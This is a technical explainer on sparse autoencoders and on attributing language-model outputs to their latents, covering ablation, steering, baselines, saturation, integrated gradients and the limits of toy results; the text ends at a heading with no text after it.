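# Attributing model outputs to sparse autoencoder features, and what small sparse autoencoders can show

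## Sparse autoencoders, features and attribution

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of learned features with an amount for each. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs because the raw internal state is a long vector of numbers that hardly anyone can read. Attribution then estimates how much each feature contributed to a given output, such as the model assigning "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome" as the next word. Much of the published work uses small SAEs or small models, while the models that companies deploy are large and usually have closed weights, so it matters a good deal how far the findings apply to deployed models.

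### From text to logits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it, so every position carries a running sum from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The numbers in the residual stream at a given layer, or inside one of the blocks, are the model's activations.

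After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A typical target for attribution is one logit or the difference between two.

### Superposition

Language models are much harder to interpret because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

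One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions, and changed how often the features were present. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times in five), it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

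This trick works far better in high-dimensional spaces. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. The drawback is interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in many others. This is tolerable only if few features are active at a time. If language models work this way, each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and one can try to recover that set. The idea that they do is a conjecture called the linear representation hypothesis, and SAEs assume it.

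### The autoencoder

Take an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, an SAE has two steps:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a list $f(x)$ of $M$ non-negative numbers, with $M$ much larger than $n$ and almost all of the numbers zero. The decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction $d_i$ (a column of $W_{dec}$) and adds up the results to rebuild $x$. A latent is one entry of this dictionary: an encoder direction, a decoder direction $d_i$ and an activation value $f_i(x)$. When the value is above zero, people say that the latent "fires". The function $\sigma$ supplies the zeros, and three versions are common:

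- ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.
- TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others alone, with a separate learned threshold for each latent.

Training minimises a loss with two terms that pull against each other:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the use of many latents. In the early ReLU versions, $S$ was the sum of the activation values; in the basic JumpReLU loss, it is the number of active latents. TopK fixes that number directly, so it needs no such penalty. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to the reconstruction error.

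The loss has no term for the model's output or for whether a human can interpret a latent. Because training never used the latents' downstream effects, Bricken and colleagues could use those effects as an independent check on the latents. For the same reason, there is no guarantee that the effects will be sensible. Transcoders are similar to SAEs, but they predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input.

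Four numbers describe a trained SAE. The first is the dictionary width, $M$. The second is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. The third is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the mean squared error from always guessing the average activation. The fourth is the increase in the model's prediction loss when the SAE is spliced into the model, so that the later layers receive $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$.

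An SAE can do well on one of the last two measures and poorly on the other, because the later layers may or may not depend on the directions that contain the unexplained part. McDougall and colleagues found roughly similar unexplained variance wherever in a layer they attached their SAEs, but a consistently larger rise in loss for those on the residual stream. They also state that the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. Bricken and colleagues reported the splice test as a share of the reduction in loss that the MLP provides. Their main dictionary, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. They advised treating such figures with considerable skepticism, partly because they expect a long tail of rare features, each of which adds very little to the share.

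Two papers from 2023 brought the method into wide use, though sparse dictionary learning dates from the 1990s. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. Bricken et al. (2023), at Anthropic, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Both groups reported latents that were easier to interpret than neurons.

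### Latents and features

The literature uses the word "feature" in two ways. *Position* (2025), which recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, uses it for the activation of a single SAE unit. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) reserves it for a concept that the model operates on, and calls the SAE's learned direction a latent, which may or may not encode such a concept. The second usage is safer because an SAE with 16,000 entries yields 16,000 latents whatever its training data, and researchers have to test whether any of them matches a feature.

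It is not entirely clear what would count as a match, because there is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered "any function of the input", which is too broad, and "a property that humans understand", which is too narrow because a network may find something people have not. They preferred a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this was slightly circular and warned against settling on a definition early.

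Latents also don't have to match features one to one. As an example of feature splitting, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation feature that breaks up into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no latent for the broader category that the model may use. In absorption, a general latent stops firing on some inputs in its category because a more specific latent covers them. For example, a latent that fires on numbers stops firing on dates once the dictionary has a latent for dates.

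A claim that two latents are the same needs to specify the measure of similarity. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare latents by decoder direction, firing pattern and effect on the output, and prove that neither of the first two constrains the other. Two SAEs can both reconstruct perfectly and contain a pair of latents with identical directions that never fire together, or a pair with perpendicular directions that always fire in proportion. The third measure is related to the second. If the rest of the model were linear, similarity of effect would equal similarity of firing multiplied by the cosine between the two directions as they arrive at the output.

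### Ablation, steering and attribution

To find out what a latent does, researchers change it and run the model on. The general edit is

$$x' = x + (c_i - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

where $c_i$ is the baseline, the value to which they set the latent. This is ablation. With a baseline of zero it subtracts the latent's whole contribution from the activation. Cunningham and colleagues also used the latent's value on another prompt as the baseline, for instance the same sentence with a different name in it.

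Steering adds a multiple of the direction, $x' = x + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i$, where $m_i$ is often the latent's largest recorded activation and $\alpha$ is a strength the experimenter picks. Unlike ablation, which removes something that was present on the prompt, steering can add something that was absent. Successful steering therefore shows that the direction can change the output, but not whether it does so on any ordinary prompt.

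Reconstruction error complicates both. An experimenter who swaps $x$ for the edited reconstruction changes the error as well as the latent. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) avoids this by computing the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ on the unedited input and adding it back unchanged, so the model with the SAE spliced in behaves exactly like the original until the experimenter edits a latent.

Target-specific attribution estimates how much each latent contributed to a stated target relative to a stated baseline. The estimates are faithful to the extent that they match the effects of actually editing the latents. Estimation is useful because there are too many latents to ablate one by one routinely. In the experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, between about 10,700 and 31,100 latents per example received a nonzero score.

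### Firing, effect and use

People conflate three questions about a latent: when it fires, how it affects an output, and whether the model uses its direction as a unit.

Enough examples of text settle the first. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. It made up only 25% of the tokens on which the latent was barely active, so a description based only on the strongest examples would have made the latent seem more specific to Arabic script than it was.

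Answering the second question requires an intervention. For the Arabic latent, the answers agreed, since setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also agreed for a latent of Cunningham and colleagues that fires on apostrophes. Removing it lowered the logit of a following "s" more than any other logit.

The tokens that make a latent fire often differ from the tokens it promotes in the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a latent in an early layer of Google's Gemma 2 that fires on the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent from a late layer promoted "hair" and produced fluent sentences about hair, although it fired on tokens other than "hair". *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature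 Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) attributes this mismatch to the architecture, because the encoder direction determines when a latent fires while the decoder direction determines what it adds to the residual stream, and either can be interpretable without the other.

The disagreement between latents' descriptions and their effects also appears outside hand-picked examples. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured how well a language model could describe each SAE's latents and how well those latents worked for steering. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.30, and it vanished once they selected the latents with the largest effect on the next token. In physics, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports latents that track data quality. That interpretation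 passed validation, but removing or imposing the latents did not change the model's estimate of direction.

A measured effect does not settle the third question. Subtracting almost any sizeable vector from the residual stream will change some logits. If the model's real unit is punctuation in general, ablating a comma latent will still change what the model predicts after a comma, and the experiment will look like a success. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

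Bolik and colleagues tested indirectly whether latents are the units. If they are, "yellow shovel" should keep the latents of "shovel" and add some for "yellow". SAEs that were wide enough behaved this way on synthetic data with known features. On real phrases, adding an adjective switched off latents that the noun alone had switched on. This is evidence against reading a list of active latents as a list of the concepts present, but it does not prove that the model lacks such units, since the dictionary may have found the wrong ones.

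### What "toy" covers

That contrast between synthetic data and real text is one reason to be careful with the word "toy", which people use for at least three situations.

With synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the true features and can check whether the SAE recovers them. But the data fit the linear, sparse picture because the experimenter designed them to. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their own toy networks.

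A tiny language model has learned from real text, but nobody knows its true features, and it may lack the ones that matter in a large model. It can also be easy to interpret for reasons that do not apply to larger models. In a one-layer transformer, a latent's effect on the logits is close to linear, so it can nearly be read off the weights. Bricken and colleagues noted that this might make their results less likely to generalise to deeper models, but they were somewhat reassured that others had found interpretable directions in deeper models too.

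In the remaining sense, a small sparse autoencoder is a narrow or briefly trained dictionary on a larger model. For one experiment on Pythia-410M, Cunningham and colleagues trained on roughly 7 million activations, compared with the 8 billion that Bricken and colleagues used for a much smaller transformer. The activations in this case are genuine, but the dictionary may merge features or miss rare ones entirely.

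### From a latent to a production model

A sentence such as "production models have a feature for deception" may begin with one latent in one SAE. To get from there to the sentence, someone has to establish several things, and each can fail even if everything above it on the list holds:

1. The latent fires where its description implies, on varied text and at weak activations as well as strong ones.
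2. Changing the latent changes the stated target, by about the amount that the attribution gave.
3. The direction is a unit for the model, rather than a fragment of one, a blend of several, or a pattern in the training text.
4. A dictionary trained again, with another random seed, width or dataset, contains the same latent.
5. The production model represents the same feature.
6. The feature plays the same part there, on the text that users actually send.

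Anyone with an open-weight model and enough computing power can work on the first four items. The fifth and sixth require activations from the production model itself, which usually only its developer can record. Excellent results from a toy SAE on the first two items therefore support a claim about that dictionary and the model it was trained on, but extending the claim to a deployed system requires other kinds of evidence.

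## What a faithful attribution must specify

An attribution is a prediction about an experiment. If a latent contributes 2 to the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome", then changing that latent in some particular way should lower the preference by about 2. The number means nothing definite until someone has described the experiment, and that takes five choices:

- the target $m$, a single number computed from the model's output
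- the baseline $c_i$, the value to which the latent goes
- the token positions at which it changes
- the intervention, meaning which latents change together and which parts of the model get to respond
- the treatment of the reconstruction error

Two researchers can use the same SAE on the same prompt, name different latents as the most important, and both be right, because they made these choices differently.

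### The first-order estimate

Take one latent at one token position, and write $m(x)$ for the target as a function of the activation vector $x$ at that position, with the rest of the prompt held fixed. Ablation adds $(c_i - f_i)\,d_i$ to the activation, and the latent's contribution is the amount by which the target drops:

$$C_i = m(x) - m\big(x + (c_i - f_i)\,d_i\big)$$

Computing this exactly takes one run of the model per latent. The usual shortcut is a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its derivatives there. For a change $\delta$ in the activation,

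$$m(x+\delta) = m(x) + \nabla m(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \dots$$

where $\nabla m(x)$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Setting $\delta = (c_i - f_i)\,d_i$ and dropping everything after the gradient term gives the first-order estimate:

$$\hat{C}_i = (f_i - c_i)\,\big(\nabla m(x)\cdot d_i\big)$$

This is the activation minus the baseline, times the slope of the target along the latent's decoder direction.

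The shortcut takes little compute because the gradient $\nabla m(x)$ is the same for every latent. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives this gradient at every layer and position. Each latent then requires one dot product. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) count two forward passes and one backward pass for all latents together when the baseline comes from a second prompt. Researchers call the method attribution patching because it approximates activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another run. Marks and colleagues define the effect as the edited target minus the original, so their signs are opposite to those used here.

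The encoder appears in the formula only through $f_i$, which determines the size of the edit. The edit itself is a vector added to the residual stream, and the rest of the model contains no encoder. An SAE with a JumpReLU threshold, where activations jump from zero, therefore causes no problem for the gradient as long as the target is the model's output.

### Choosing the target

Suppose a model is choosing between answers A and B, and three latents have the values below. The baseline is zero, and "slope" means the gradient along the latent's decoder direction.

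| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Slope of A's logit | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Slope of B's logit | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Attribution to A | 7.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Slope of A minus B | 0.05 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Attribution to A minus B | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 |

Activation, gradient and attribution to the difference between the logits of A and B each rank a different latent first. Latent 1 has the largest activation and the largest attribution to A's logit, but it raises B's logit almost as much. A latent for "the next word is a city" might do this for "Paris" and "Rome", and it would explain why the model names a city but have little to do with which one. Latent 2 has the largest attribution to the difference, so it is the one that separates the answers. Latent 3 has the largest gradient, which would make it the best choice for pushing the model towards A, but it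 is inactive on this prompt and contributed nothing.

All three rankings are valid. Attribution to A alone is the right quantity for explaining why A's logit is high, but not why the model chose A over B. A list of top latents looks equally convincing whichever of the two it is used to explain.

A difference of log-probabilities is the same target as a difference of logits, because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total. For the prompt "The teacher", for example, Marks and colleagues use $\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. The log-probability of a single answer is a different target, since it also depends on the logits of every other token in the vocabulary.

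A long completion has no single rival token to compare against. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a post from OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead sample two completions of the same prompt, one that shows the behaviour of interest and one that does not. They compute attributions to the log-probability of each completion and subtract. The attributions of latents that support both completions, perhaps because they concern the topic or the language, mostly cancel. The result still depends on the pair, since the two completions can also differ in length or tone.

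### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that attribution requires a baseline, because people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They studied network inputs, where a black image can represent the absence of an object. For latents, the obvious baseline is zero, since most latents are zero most of the time.

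Zero is a less natural baseline for a latent that fires on nearly every token, because setting it to zero puts the model in an unusual state. A mean baseline compares the latent with its ordinary level. If the three latents in the table have means of 7.5, 0.1 and 0.5, their attributions to A minus B become 0.025, 1.9 and −1.5. Latent 1's attribution falls nearly to zero because its activation of 8 is close to its mean. Latent 3 now has a large negative attribution although it is off. This is reasonable, because the model would favour A more strongly if latent 3 were at its usual level.

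The third common baseline is the latent's value on a matched prompt, such as "The teachers" in place of "The teacher". This isolates whatever differs between the two prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes that only latents whose activations differ between them can get a nonzero score. In an experiment on verb agreement, a latent for "a verb comes next" could fire equally on both prompts and so score zero, even if the model could not do the task without it.

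The choice of baseline often depends on the available data. Marks and colleagues use the matched prompt as the baseline when they have pairs, and zero when they have only single inputs. Scores computed with different baselines are not comparable, even for the same latent in the same SAE.

### Token positions and the reconstruction error

A latent has a separate activation, and so a separate attribution, at each token. Marks and colleagues keep the positions separate when all their sentences follow one template, so the same latent at the subject and at the verb counts as two items. When the texts share no template, they sum the latent's effects over positions and then average over texts.

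Summing a latent's contributions over positions can hide effects that cancel. A latent that contributes 3 at the subject and −3 at a later noun gets a total of zero. Averaging over the tokens of the prompt, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing do, dilutes effects concentrated at a few tokens. A latent that contributes 10 at one token of a 200-token prompt averages 0.05, which is less than a latent that contributes 0.1 at every token. Either choice is acceptable, but the positions have to match those in the ablation used to check the result. A score summed over the whole prompt predicts the effect of ablating the latent at every position, so ablating it only at the last token doesn't test that prediction.

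A researcher must also decide whether to drop the reconstruction error $e$, hold it fixed, or give it an attribution of its own.

If the error term $e = x - \hat{x}$ is dropped, the later layers receive $\hat{x}$, so the gradient is taken at a different point and describes a somewhat different model. If the SAE reconstructs $x$ poorly, the attributions may be faithful to the patched model and wrong about the original. Holding $e$ fixed, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, avoids this. But if a latent captures only part of a feature, $e$ may contain some of the rest, and ablating the latent would then leave that part in place.

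Marks and colleagues include the SAE's errors in their analysis by drawing the model as a graph whose nodes are latents and error vectors, each at a given layer and position. An error node gets a first-order score in the same way as a latent, by taking the dot product of the gradient and the change in $e$ between the two prompts. These scores show how much of an effect passes through what the SAE missed, but a single score for a whole vector doesn't show what the vector contains. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted both of the models they studied.

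Marks and colleagues describe an easy mistake in implementing this in their appendix. If the code computes $e$ as $x - \hat{x}$ and then passes on $\hat{x} + e$, the sum equals $x$ whatever the latents do, so every latent gets a gradient of zero. Treating $e$ as a constant when computing gradients fixes this but cuts off the gradient to earlier layers, which they restore with a second adjustment. The chain rule gives the same number for a latent more simply, as the dot product of $d_i$ and the gradient with respect to $x$.

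### Saturation

The first-order estimate assumes that the slope stays about the same from the latent's activation to its baseline. When the slope changes a lot, the estimate can be off by a factor of thirty or more.

Suppose a latent with activation 6 adds its value directly to the logit difference between A and B, the only two possible answers, and nothing else contributes. The probability of A is then the sigmoid of that difference, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At 6 the sigmoid is nearly flat, with a value of 0.9975 and a slope of 0.0025. With a zero baseline, the first-order estimate of the latent's effect on the probability is $6 \times 0.0025$, or about 0.015. Ablating the latent lowers the probability from 0.9975 to 0.5, a drop of about 0.50. Most researchers would discard the first-order score as noise, even though the latent accounts for the model's entire preference for A.

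With the logit difference as the target, the estimate and the true effect are both 6. This is a good reason to prefer logits to probabilities, but no choice of target removes the plateaus inside the model. The best-known case is attention. An attention head's weights come from a softmax, and once nearly all the weight is on one token, small changes to the softmax's inputs hardly change the weights. *AtP* (2024) identifies saturated attention as one of two common causes of false negatives, meaning components that matter but get low scores. Its fix is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after it.

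Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along the path from the baseline to the actual value. For inputs $x$ and baseline $x'$, the attribution to entry $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 6. The slope starts at 0.25, falls towards zero, and averages 0.083. Multiplying this average by 6 gives 0.50, the true effect. When a single latent moves alone, this method always gives the true effect because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of the slope is the change in the function.

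People usually average the slope over a few points. Marks and colleagues use ten equally spaced points, including the baseline but not the actual value. On the sigmoid this gives 0.57, which is too high because the curve is steepest at the baseline. Taking the ten slopes at the midpoints of the intervals instead gives 0.50. Both are much better than 0.015, but each extra point requires another forward and backward pass.

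### When latents interact

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that when all the inputs move together along the path from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, their attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. This is one of several axioms proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues. Another is that an input must get a nonzero attribution if changing it alone changes the output. The plain gradient violates this axiom. For example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat, so its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero even though the output differs from its baseline value.

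They also prove that integrated gradients is the only method in its family that always gives equal attributions to inputs with equal roles and equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness results each fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so they single out one method from a family already chosen. The proof therefore doesn't show that integrated gradients finds the true contributions.

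Attribution methods can disagree even when the target and baseline are fixed, as an example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows. The target is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, both baselines are zero, and the actual values are $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to $x_1$. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over all orders in which the inputs could change one at a time, assigns ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". Single ablations assign 1 to each input, because setting either one to zero takes the target from 1 to 0, so the contributions add up to twice the total change.

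If latents interact, the contribution of latent 1 depends on the values of the other latents while latent 1 changes. Integrated gradients takes less time if all the latents of a layer move along the path together, because one set of gradients then works for all of them. The scores still add up to the total change, but a single score no longer equals the effect of ablating that latent alone.

Because latents depend on one another, a sum of first-order scores may also fail to predict the effect of ablating a group. The expansion for a group includes terms for every pair of latents, and single-latent scores omit these terms.

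### How far off the estimate is

The Taylor expansion helps identify which scores to distrust. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of the first-order estimate as $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$ plus a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the edit's size. A second backward pass computes the quadratic term without building the full matrix $H$. They divide the size of this term by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. If the score is near zero, the estimate is probably fine, and if it is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate.

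On the sigmoid example, the reliability score is about 3, a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate from 0.015 to 0.059, which is better but still poor, because the curve's shape on the plateau is a poor guide to the steep part further down. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the edit into several smaller steps and apply the correction at each one. With five steps, the estimate for the sigmoid is 0.49.

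Zhang and Wang found that most of the error for a neuron arose downstream of the edit. The curvature of the whole network along the edit was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it, and corrections based on this local curvature were worse than none. The same should apply to latents, since a latent's edit passes through the same later layers, but Zhang and Wang tested the model's own components and left SAEs for future work. They recommend scoring everything with the faster estimate, flagging scores that look unreliable, and correcting only those. For models with 8 billion parameters or more, they estimate that integrated gradients takes roughly 25 GPU-days per task.

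A reliability score can itself be unreliable, because it divides by an estimate that may be near zero. The estimate is near zero when a component affects the target through several routes whose effects cancel, and a small error in any one route then swamps the result. *AtP* identifies such cancellation as the other main source of false negatives, and proposes dropping routes at random during the backward pass so that the positive and negative effects don't always cancel. It also proposes a check that needs no theory, which is to set aside the high-scoring components, patch random subsets of the rest, and see whether this has any effect.

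Attribution is more complicated if the target is a latent in the next layer's SAE rather than the model's output. Attribution graphs, which connect latents across layers, have many such targets. With a TopK SAE, a latent just below the cutoff has an activation of zero, and a tiny change can push it into the top $K$, where its activation jumps to a substantial value. A derivative cannot capture this jump. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) zeroed single latents in five public pairs of TopK SAEs and found that the set of active latents one layer later changed in 74% to 89% of cases. The standard graph keeps the original set, so it misses every latent that enters or leaves.

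Li's alternative adds the predicted changes to all the encoder's scores and then selects the top $K$ again. On one pair from Pythia-70M, this cut the median relative error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change scores 1. However, a graph that is more faithful to the next SAE can be less faithful to the model. On the subject–verb task that Li tried, reselecting made predictions of the model's output worse, because the latents that entered and left the top $K$ implied a larger change in the activation than the model actually made.

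### Four versions of the score

Most published attributions multiply a difference by a slope, but the definitions of those two terms vary enough that two scores for the same latent can differ completely.

The simplest version is direct logit attribution. It multiplies a latent's activation by the dot product of its decoder direction with the difference between the two answers' unembedding vectors, $f_i\, d_i\cdot(u_A - u_B)$, and treats the model's final normalization step as a fixed scaling. It needs no backward pass, but it measures only the latent's direct contribution to the output, so it suits the last layers. A latent in an early layer may affect the output only through later computations, and its score would then be near zero.

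*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) extends the direct approach to the whole network by making the network linear. It replaces each MLP with a transcoder and holds the attention patterns at their values on the prompt. This makes every connection between active latents a fixed weight, and a latent's score is its activation times the gradient of the target. The scores of the graph's starting nodes (those with no inputs, such as the latents for the word embeddings) add up exactly to the target, with no Taylor approximation.

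A single contribution in such a graph can exceed the total. In GPT-2 Small, Ge and colleagues examined a latent that fires inside square brackets and found that one latent from an earlier layer accounted for 314% of its activation on one token. Other latents presumably reduced the activation.

The attributions are exact for the linear graph but not for the original model. Because the graph freezes attention, it omits any effect a latent has on where a head attends, and Ge and colleagues have to trace the attention scores in a separate step. They also remove the SAE errors from the graph because they consider them uninterpretable. They see avoiding interventions as an advantage, since other parts of a model sometimes compensate for an ablated part and make it look less important than it was. This is a fair argument when the claim is about what happened on the original run, but a claim about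 what the model would do without the latent has to include the compensation.

Marks and colleagues stay closer to the original model. They leave its MLPs and attention in place, keep the errors as nodes, and approximate the effects with gradients or integrated gradients. Their scores approximate the results of an experiment that anyone with the weights can run on the actual model. They found the first-order approximation accurate for most latents, except in the earliest layers, where it underestimated the effects.

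Dupre la Tour and Mossing use a different quantity in place of the latent's activation. For simplicity they ignore the encoder and take the projection of the whole activation vector onto the decoder direction. With $\bar{a}$ for the average activation over many prompts and $m$ for the log-probability of the completion, their score at one token is

$$\delta_i = \big((a - \bar{a})\cdot d_i\big)\,\big(\nabla m\cdot d_i\big)$$

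The slope is the same as before, but a projection replaces $f_i - c_i$ as the first factor. Decoder directions overlap, so a vector made up entirely of one latent has a nonzero projection onto the directions of many others. Suppose latent 1 has direction $(1, 0)$, latent 2 has direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation is $(5, 0)$, with only latent 1 on. The projection onto latent 2's direction is 3. If the average activation is zero and the slope along that direction is 1, latent 2 scores 3 by this formula but 0 by the formula with $f_i$ and a zero baseline.

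A high score in this version is evidence about a direction in the residual stream, which the SAE supplied, and does not imply that the SAE's latent fired. That may be enough to pick candidates for steering, which is how Dupre la Tour and Mossing then tested them, because steering adds the direction whether or not the latent is on. But using projections weakens their reason for recommending attribution over the plain gradient. They argue that the gradient finds latents that could cause a completion, while attribution is limited to latents that are also active on the prompt. With projections, "active" includes latents that the encoder set to zero.

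### Why watching the model is not enough

Many studies pick latents by observation instead of using gradients, which require access to the model's weights and some care. They collect prompts, record which latents fire and what the model outputs, and look for correlations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such data generally cannot determine what an intervention would do.

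They start by defining attribution for a stated edit. Let $H$ be the activations on a random prompt (here a vector, not the Hessian), $F(H)$ the output, and $\Delta(H)$ the vector that the intervention adds while keeping the SAE error. The attribution is the average first-order effect:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big]$$

For steering, $\Delta$ is the same on every prompt. For ablation it varies, since it depends on how strongly the latent fires.

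The proof is easiest to follow with two prompts, whose activations are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Choose a direction $v$ perpendicular to $x_1 - x_2$, and consider the functions

$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\,v\cdot(x - x_1)$$

for any number $t$. At $x_1$ the added term is zero. At $x_2$ it is also zero, because $v$ is perpendicular to the difference. All these functions therefore produce exactly the same outputs on both prompts, and every correlation, significance test or regression gives the same result for each. But their slopes along $v$ differ by $t$, which can be any number at all. Someone who has seen only the two prompts can't tell whether steering along $v$ would raise the output, lower it or do nothing.

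Adding prompts is of limited help because the argument holds whenever the average edit points at least partly outside the space spanned by the differences between the observed activations. With ten prompts, those differences span at most nine dimensions, and a residual stream has hundreds or thousands.

The result rules out inferring the effect of an edit from firing patterns and outputs alone, without some further assumption about the model. Guo and colleagues assume that adding a linear term always gives another admissible function. A language model is arguably not free to be any function, and $F_t$ with an enormous $t$ is arguably implausible, so a narrower class of functions could in principle exclude some of the alternatives. Requiring the function to be smooth isn't enough, because a linear term has no curvature. Anyone with the weights can avoid the problem by measuring the slope directly,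 which takes one backward pass per prompt.

Even with unlimited prompts, a correlation can point to the wrong latent. Suppose the activation has two coordinates that are always equal, $H = (X, X)$, and the output is the second coordinate. A linear probe (a regression that predicts the output from one measurement of the activations) on the first coordinate fits perfectly with a slope of 1, which implies that raising that coordinate by 1 would raise the output by 1. But the output depends only on the second coordinate, so steering the first does nothing and its true attribution is 0. Something similar can happen with an SAE if two latents nearly always fire together and the model uses only one of them.

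Guo and colleagues show that the gap between what a linear probe implies and the attribution is always made up of three terms:

- **Curvature across prompts.** The probe fits one straight line through all the prompts, while the attribution uses the average local slope. For an output of $x^3$ with activations of −1 and 1, the line has slope 1 and the local slope is 3 at both points. They call this the Stein residual.
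- **Omitted variables.** The probe's measurement rises and falls with everything correlated with it, but the edit moves only one direction, perhaps at one token. This accounts for the whole gap in the $(X, X)$ example. It also covers a latent that never fires at the final token: a probe that reads only that token implies that ablating the latent has no effect, whatever it does elsewhere in the prompt.
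- **Edits that vary with sensitivity.** Ablation makes a large edit where the latent fires strongly. If the model also happens to be more sensitive on those prompts, multiplying the average edit by the average slope gives the wrong answer. Steering has no such term because its edit is constant.

In their example of the last term, the activation is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the output is $x^2/4$, and the edit sets the activation to zero. The probe implies a change of −½ and the attribution is −1. Setting the activation to zero changes the output by −1 on half the prompts and by 0 on the others, an average of −½. Although they do not remark on it, the probe is right about the ablation here, and the first-order attribution is off by a factor of two because the slope at 2 is steeper than the average slope between 0 and 2. Attribution in this sense is exact only for small edits, so the effect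 of a full-sized edit needs to be checked directly. On the public models that Guo and colleagues tested, attribution did predict single-latent ablations much better than the probe did.

### Necessity, sufficiency and sole mechanism

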